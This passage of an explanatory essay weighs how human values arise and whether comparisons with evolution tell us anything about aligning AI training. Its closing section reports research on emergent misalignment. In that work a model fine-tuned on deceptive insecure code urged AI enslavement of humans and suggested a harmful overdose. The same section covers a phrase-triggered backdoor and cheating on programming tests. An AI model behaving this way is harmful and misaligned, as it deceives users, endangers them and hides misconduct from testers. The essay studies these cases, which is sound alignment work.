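The shard theorists replied that they had never claimed the circuits were the same in everyone. They pointed to the domestication of foxes, in which breeders select the animals least afraid of people. This couldn't have worked unless the foxes had differed genetically in what they found rewarding or frightening, and the shard theorists expected people to differ in the same way. A small inherited difference in how much a person enjoys company could lead, over decades, to large differences in how they vote, worship and choose a job.

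Miller also argued that if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience then takes over, heritability should fall as people get older. It often rises instead. In one review, the heritability of intelligence is about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Some values can't appear until later in life, because three-year-olds have no pattern of sexual jealousy or investment decisions.

Byrnes thought that if people learn from inherited rewards, we should expect heritability to rise with age. He imagined a girl called Alice whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, so she can't be authoritarian as a child. By adulthood she will have read more, met more people and lived in more places, so she is much more likely to have come across ideas that suit her. He admitted that he had no idea what kind of reward function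 could have this effect. He also thought that the reward function changes as the body matures, for example when the sex drive increases at puberty.

Research on political attitudes fits this account. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported that genes explained none of the variation in political attitudes among American children and teenagers, while the family environment explained much of it. A substantial genetic influence appeared at around age 20, among people who had left their parents' home. The finding is consistent with both Byrnes's explanation and a gene that switches on at 20, but the link with leaving home makes his more plausible.

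Third, Miller cited brain scans showing that genes influence the structure and connections of the whole cortex, not just those of the older regions below it. Byrnes answered that shard theory's claim was about local wiring. He agreed that the large-scale plan of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and that it makes certain areas more likely to learn certain kinds of patterns. Programmers do something similar when they decide which layers of an artificial network connect to which, though all of the network's information about images still comes from training.

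Turner pointed out that differences in mathematical ability are partly genetic, although evolution can hardly have selected for skill at algebra, which gave our ancestors no advantage. He suggested that genes affect mathematical ability indirectly, for example by changing how fast some brain regions learn or how their neurons are first connected. He thought that if genes can affect mathematical ability this way, they can affect values this way too.

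One commenter told Miller that heritability could not support the conclusions he had drawn from it. When Miller asked which measure of genetic influence would be better, the commenter had none to suggest, and added that human values were probably largely genetic.

The commenter's heritability figure of 40% to 50% is correct. It is strong evidence against the theory that experience explains nearly all differences between people, though hardly anyone in this exchange held that theory. It can't show whether genes specify a value or slightly adjust a reward from which the value develops.

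Miller's more basic objection, which doesn't depend on heritability, is that biologists should start from the problem a trait solves and leave the wiring until later, as they do successfully with other animals. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and a biologist can see what these are for without knowing how the genome builds them. He called it a failure of imagination to conclude that genes can't produce a fear of death just because nobody can see how they would.

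Turner answered with a hypothetical example. Suppose that some underwater currents are deadly and adult frogs learn to recognise them, but nothing a frog can sense from birth distinguishes them from safe ones. Evolution might then be unable to make frogs afraid of these currents, however many frogs died. A biologist would notice the frog's many successful adaptations but would probably never notice the missing one. Turner therefore argued that the success of Miller's method in other species is weak evidence that genes are not limited in this way. This is a fair point about what biologists tend to notice, but a real example would be more persuasive.

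### Babies who watch a climber

Developmental psychologists have looked for values that appear before babies could have learned much. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. Then either a second character pushed it up or a third pushed it back down. When the babies could choose between these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. When the characters pushed an object that had no eyes and didn't move by itself, the babies showed no preference, so they didn't simply like upward pushing.

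Other laboratories got mixed results. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and found that babies chose whichever character they had seen with the bouncing. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian (2018) pooled studies using various scenes of this kind and still found that about two in three babies preferred the kinder character.

The largest test so far is ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents followed one protocol that they had published in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the scene with the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what one would expect from chance. In the scene with the lifeless object, 56% chose the character that had pushed it up, which was also too close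 to half to count as a preference.

This is strong evidence against the 2007 result as originally reported, since a preference shared by nearly 90% of babies would have been unmistakable in a sample of that size. It is weaker evidence against any early preference for kindness. The laboratories used recorded scenes, which may hold a baby's attention less well than wooden figures moving in front of it. Alessandra Geraci and colleagues (2025) later reported that babies about five days old looked longer at a scene of helping than at a scene of hindering, but this was a single small study, and babies may look longer at something without preferring it.

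A preference for helpers at six months would not show that values are innate, because by then a baby has been awake for well over a thousand hours, mostly with people who help it, and may have learned from them to approach helpers. Nor would a lack of preference show that kindness is learned, since unlearned traits such as beards can appear later in life.

### Moral rules in different societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgments, 961 of which were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly from someone could earn admiration because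 it showed the thief wasn't afraid.

Near-universal rules count against the claim about upbringing, because they suggest a child would pick up much the same list in any of the 60 societies. They don't show where the list comes from. Curry and colleagues think the rules solve problems of cooperation that arise wherever people live in groups. Evolution could have built in a liking for those solutions, but each society could also have worked them out and taught them to its children. The records also contain only what anthropologists chose to write down, and a short list of approved behaviours leaves out a lot of disagreement over which one matters most when two conflict.

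Studies that ask people in different places the same specific question find more variation. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told people in ten populations, eight of them small-scale societies, stories about thefts, poisonings and other harms, and varied whether the harm was deliberate. People in Los Angeles judged a deliberate harm much more severely than an accidental one, but on the Fijian island of Yasawa, intention made very little difference.

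Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran a bargaining experiment called the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low, but the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an unwelcome obligation.

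Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) played the same game with twins in Sweden and estimated that genes accounted for more than 40% of the differences in which offers people would refuse. The two results are compatible, because genes help explain why one Swede is more likely than another to refuse a stingy offer, and the society people grow up in has a large effect on which offers they regard as stingy.

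## Whether the comparison carries over to training AI systems

People who compare AI training with human development disagree about which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

Developers train most chatbots in two phases. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict each next piece of text in trillions of words. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the network on a much smaller set of examples, or reward it for good answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model's scores become the reward for the first network. Everything the first network learns in both phases is stored in its weights.

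Writers have matched this process to human history in three main ways:

| In humans | Lifetime comparison | Pretraining comparison | Fitness comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Developers trying out designs | Pretraining | All of training |
| Genome | Code, architecture and reward function | Pretrained weights | Trained weights |
| Learning after birth | Training | Fine-tuning, and learning within a conversation | Whatever happens after training |

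Shard theorists use the lifetime comparison. People who fear that AI systems will pursue unintended goals often use the fitness comparison, because evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people now use birth control.

### Weights and genomes

One problem with the pretraining comparison is that a model can be much larger than the genome. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 GB, more than 1,300 times the genome's 750 MB. Researchers can often remove nine-tenths of a network's weights without much loss, but that would still leave 100 GB.

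A genome and a model's weights also hold different kinds of things. Patel put this objection to Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). Patel said that a model's weights are already a brain, whereas a brain has to grow from a sperm and an egg. He thought evolution had supplied an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

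Karpathy largely agreed. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because, like evolution, it provides a starting point from which learning by reward can work. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, and he doesn't think it learned to do so by trial and error. In a blog post from the same month, which MarketNews reposted, he argued that billions of parameters need a rich training signal of their own, and that rerunning evolution to supply one isn't practical, so documents from the internet are the substitute. He expects the result to be a different kind of intelligence from an animal's, so he is wary of drawing lessons from brains.

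Karpathy also separates two effects of pretraining, which are that the network picks up facts and that it develops general procedures for solving problems. He suspects the facts hold the network back and would like to find a way to remove many of them. A network with fewer facts might resemble a newborn more closely, but nobody knows how small it could be.

The lifetime comparison fits the sizes better. Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code, or a few dozen kilobytes. The code is this short because it relies on large software libraries and a working computer, much as a genome relies on a living cell. But none of it specifies what the model should value. As Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the values of current systems depend much more on the training data than on the architecture.

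The order of learning also differs. A child has drives before it has any concept of friendship or debt, so Turner could ask how the genome attaches rewards to concepts that don't exist yet. Pretraining exposes a network to millions of pages about friendship and debt before fine-tuning begins, so the developers' signal can attach to concepts the network already has.

### Cotra's genome anchor

Ajeya Cotra used the size of the genome for a different purpose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using several biological yardsticks that she called anchors.

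For the genome anchor, she assumed a system with the processing power of a human brain and as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The research institute Epoch AI says she then estimated the amount of training data from how existing networks improve with size. She also assumed that each piece of data would take several years to produce. A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every word, but evolution gets feedback on a change to the genome only after animals have lived with it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that the anchor depends on an implicit assumption that the training process is structured like evolution.

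The genome anchor's 750 million parameters looked small even in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, over 230 times as many, and was still far below human level. The comparison shows that genome length can't be used to predict the number of weights in a network trained the ordinary way. It doesn't refute the anchor, because GPT-3 learned directly from text, while evolution shaped a compact description that a decoder turns into a brain.

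Cotra's overall forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her with predicting the AI boom but considers that date no longer plausible. The forecast combined several anchors, so its failure is only weak evidence about the genome anchor.

### Two levels of learning

Pope's essay is the most thorough criticism of the fitness comparison. It won a $50,000 prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The essay argues against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities leapt far ahead of anything evolution had built into the brain.

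Pope traces the human leap to the way evolution works on two levels. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only the genome carries over, and selection changes it slightly in each generation. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, against a single update of the genome. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

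Updates are a crude unit because two updates can carry different amounts of information, but counting bits leads to a similar conclusion. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day retains about 840 million bits in 20 years. Hledík and colleagues illustrated their bound with 600 bits of genetic information per generation, and Kimura's rate was 0.29 bits per generation. One person therefore learns between a million and three billion times as much as a generation of selection adds to the genome.

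AI developers spend most of their computation on one long training run, whereas evolution in effect ran billions of short ones and deleted the results. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation tuning GPT-4's design as it used on the final run. So AI development has no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. Pope accepts that AI systems could bring rapid progress by speeding up AI research, but he thinks that process would be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

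Pope uses the same distinction to reinterpret the gap between ancient and modern behaviour. He regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data, because they started with roughly the same genome but learned from different surroundings. The fitness comparison instead treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. On Pope's reading, the difference in behaviour doesn't show how a trained system will act somewhere new.

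This weakens the fitness comparison considerably, but one part of it still holds. Many people move to very different surroundings as adults and keep the drives that evolution fixed long before. A taste for sugar can harm a person in a city full of cheap sweets, however long they have lived there.

### The hopeful inference

The lifetime comparison leads to a more optimistic conclusion. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Pope made this argument in the essay *AI is easy to control* in late 2023. Belrose (2023) had published much of it a few months earlier in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

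Belrose starts with the limits of the human reward system. Its signals must be simple enough for the genome to encode, and people can easily trick them, for example with calorie-free sweeteners. Parents and teachers work from outside the brain with crude tools such as praise, punishment and good examples. Yet nearly everyone develops empathy for friends, parental feelings and a wish for revenge when someone harms them, and most people absorb their culture's values fairly well.

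Developers have far better tools than evolution had. They can read every weight in a network and adjust it by gradient descent. They choose everything the network reads, and they can reset it and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They can also use a much larger reward function. A reward model with a billion one-byte weights, small by current standards, takes up 1 GB, which is more than the whole human genome. Byrnes guesses that the drives behind human compassion amount to hundreds of lines of simplified code. At 1,000 bits per line, 300 lines would come to less than 40 KB. Belrose argues that if 40 KB of rewards and an ordinary childhood can produce a decent person, developers with gigabytes and full access should do at least as well with a system of human ability.

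She claims that people develop the values that their reward system predictably produces in their surroundings, which avoids the obvious objection that they didn't turn out as evolution "wanted". With AI systems, she writes, "we are the innate reward system". Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%.

Premises 1 to 5 are not enough to establish the hopeful conclusion. If values are mostly learned from a few simple rewards, then at least one short reward function works for human children. The conclusion also requires that developers can find a suitable one, that it works without a human childhood, and that it keeps working as the system becomes more capable.

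### The missing childhood

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes disputes the credit that the essay gives to upbringing. Most people might turn out decent because they inherit drives that make them want to fit in and be kind, or because adults gradually shape them with rewards and punishments. Byrnes leans towards the first explanation. He compares the idea that parents produce kind adults to the idea that they produce adults with four-chambered hearts. On this view, neglect or lead poisoning can ruin either outcome, but evolution is mainly responsible for both.

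If Byrnes is right, the ease of raising children is little evidence of how easy it is to train a system that lacks those drives. RLHF doesn't supply them either, because a reward model learns which answers adults prefer, and Byrnes stresses that adult preferences are very different from the drives they grew out of. In his example of laughter, the innate part probably involves certain hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, whereas an adult's sense of humour includes puns and political satire. RLHF might capture the sense of humour, but it doesn't copy the drive. So the simplicity of human drives is no evidence about how well RLHF works.

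Upbringing could matter even if innate drives mostly determine human values. In the comments on Byrnes's post, the researcher Seth Herd agreed that little DNA and few circuits probably encode kindness. But evolution tuned them to work specifically in an ordinary human childhood, and he doubted that the same mechanisms would produce a kind AI system under very different training.

Pretraining partly makes up for a language model's lack of a childhood, because the model learns from text by people who had one. That text contains a great deal about what kindness is and how people show it. Byrnes concedes that many of Pope and Belrose's claims look plausible for systems trained like current language models, though he finds some pessimistic accounts of those systems plausible too. He is concerned about future systems that learn mainly from rewards, more as brains do, because he expects these to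 be the powerful ones.

Belrose replied that her argument doesn't depend on language models and should hold for any system whose circuits developers adjust directly, including the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind. She said that by calling developers "the innate reward system" she meant only that they adjust the circuits directly. This reply makes her case depend on the quality of the developers' tools, so the small size of the human reward function adds little to it.

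Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to harm people, because the circuits for the plan could do something more useful for the task. Byrnes answers that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain's learning erasing it. He suspects that reward learning in brains is cruder than gradient descent, and that brain-like AI would have the same weakness. Belrose asks why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire. Neither has settled whether a desire that never affects behaviour would hinder a network enough for training to remove it.

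### Short but hard to find

A short reward function can still be hard to find. A typical encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a wrong guess gives no hint about which to try next. The length of the right answer limits how much information a search has to supply, but how long the search takes depends on how much can be learned from each wrong guess.

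Evolution got useful feedback, since people with a slightly better reward function could leave slightly more descendants. But each trial lasted a whole life. With an effective population of 10,000 over 250,000 generations, the human line alone went through about 2.5 billion trials, or roughly 60 billion years of experience, and it started with social drives that selection had already tested in earlier mammals. Developers who searched the same way would have to train a system to maturity every time they changed the reward.

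Byrnes asks why it should matter that a simple solution exists if nobody knows what it is. In the same comments, the writer Kaj Sotala answered that if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment on minds and inspect their insides should need less theory and less trial and error to reproduce them. That is reasonable, and neuroscientists may eventually copy the circuits from the brain instead of searching for them. Byrnes is working on this himself, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he still describes finding code that would give an AI system good social motives as an unsolved problem. He does argue in *Reward Function Design* that human instincts seem to show that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless.

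Byrnes has used AlphaZero to illustrate how completely a system's complicated preferences can depend on getting a simple reward function right. Its reward for chess was one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. From this the program learned preferences among board positions that would take millions of bits to describe. Reversing the sign of the reward would have produced a program that preferred to lose.

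A commenter called the reversed sign an extreme case and expected most small changes to do little harm. If evolution found the right circuits easily, many similar reward functions would probably work too. The evidence from animals and people is mixed. Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in only about 0.4% of their DNA letters, yet chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups and observers have hardly ever reported bonobos doing so, though differences in food supply may explain part of this. Herd mentions people with sociopathic traits who had normal upbringings. They share nearly all their DNA with everyone else, which suggests that small changes can remove concern for others. But such people are a small minority, even though everyone's genome carries many slightly harmful mutations.

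### Descendants and birth control

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a short reply to the essay, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He expected an AI system to predict easily what people want, and to care about things that coincide with it during training. He thought those things would stop matching what people want when the system's surroundings and abilities changed, just as human wants stopped matching what helps reproduction once people could invent birth control and ice cream.

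Belrose had already offered an answer, arguing that the values an AI system appears to have during training are the ones to expect later. In her analogy, an anthropologist who observed people 100,000 years ago would never have concluded that they were trying to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, care for children and revenge, might have predicted that these would last, and would have been right.

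Whether the human case counts as a success or a failure depends on whether developers are compared to evolution or to the reward system. If they are like evolution, they want something specific and get something else. If they are like the reward system, they get whatever values the rewards produce, and the question is whether they can predict those values. Belrose's anthropologist has an easier task than a developer, because the anthropologist observes people who are already adults. Someone who had never met a human being and knew only that sugar, smiles and warmth are rewarding would have found it much harder to predict loyalty or satire.

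There is also reason to expect developers to do better than evolution here, because they can directly reward the conduct they want, using concepts the network has already learned. People had no concept of genetic fitness until the last century or so, and evolution could not reward them for it directly. Soares's worry still applies, because developers could reward good conduct without producing a system that cares about it.

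In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether powerful AI will have something like approval reward, the drive that makes other people's good opinion pleasant. He thinks humans and today's language models both have something like it. Whether later systems will have it depends on how developers choose to train them, so it can't be inferred from the size of the genome.

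### The length of a specification

AI companies now publish descriptions of how their systems should behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the character the company wants its model Claude to have. It runs to roughly 23,000 words, or about 140 KB at six bytes per word. The genome could store over 5,000 times as much, and its constrained part alone more than 400 times as much. But the constitution is still several times longer than Byrnes's few hundred lines for the drives behind compassion.

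These ratios have little meaning, because a description's length depends on what information the decoder already has. A person's genome takes up far less space on a computer that holds the reference sequence. The constitution likewise takes up less space for a reader who knows English, about 17 KB at about one bit per character. It would be shorter still for a reader who also knew what most people mean by honesty and good judgment.

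Suppose a network has learned to imitate 1,000 kinds of writer, including a careful nurse. Telling it to answer as a careful nurse would take about 30 letters, and choosing one writer out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, but that choice determines thousands of details about tone, caution and medical knowledge. The same 30 letters would not produce those details in an untrained network. Nearly all the information is in the trained weights, as it was in the decoder that already contained complete plans for a cat and a dog.

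A specification also takes effect differently from a genome. Cells act on DNA directly, whereas the constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and training has to produce it. Anthropic uses the document to generate further training examples, so the signal that reaches the network is much larger than 140 KB. Training can also fail to instil what the document describes, however clearly it is written.

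### A small training set with broad effects

If fine-tuning selects among characters that a network has already learned, a small set of examples could change much more than it explicitly covers. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found such an effect by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Even at 1,000 words per example, that would be less than a millionth of the 15 trillion word fragments that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

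The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions, chosen partly because they drew out bad answers, about 20% of its replies were harmful or hostile to people. Some replies claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such replies. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Training on only 500 examples had a much weaker effect.

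Their control experiments show that the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, as did one trained to write the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. Only the original training examples portrayed someone deceiving a user. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Its hostility then appeared only with the phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed it.

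Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning selects a character. OpenAI researchers (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. At Anthropic, a team led by Monte MacDiarmid (2025) saw broad misconduct emerge in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The misconduct largely disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable there.

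Follow-ups in 2026 suggest that the effect occurs in more than one model. The version that Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in January reports bad answers in as many as 50% of cases, depending on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why models don't learn only the narrow task. They found that a model can learn to misbehave on a single subject, but only if training adds a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. General misconduct fitted the training examples better and held up better when the weights were disturbed.

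Some of these results are encouraging for Belrose and Pope. A modest training signal changed a network's behavior on subjects the signal didn't cover, and a smaller one changed it back. If training generalizes this readily from bad examples, it may do so from good ones. The experiments are consistent with Pope's argument that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, but what counted as similar for the model differed from what its trainers would have considered similar.

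These results are harder to reconcile with Belrose's claim that it is easy to predict which values a training signal will produce. In hindsight, a programmer who hides flaws from a customer is obviously a bad character, and Belrose's rule might have given the right answer. But Soligo and colleagues note that experts surveyed before they saw the original result failed to predict it.
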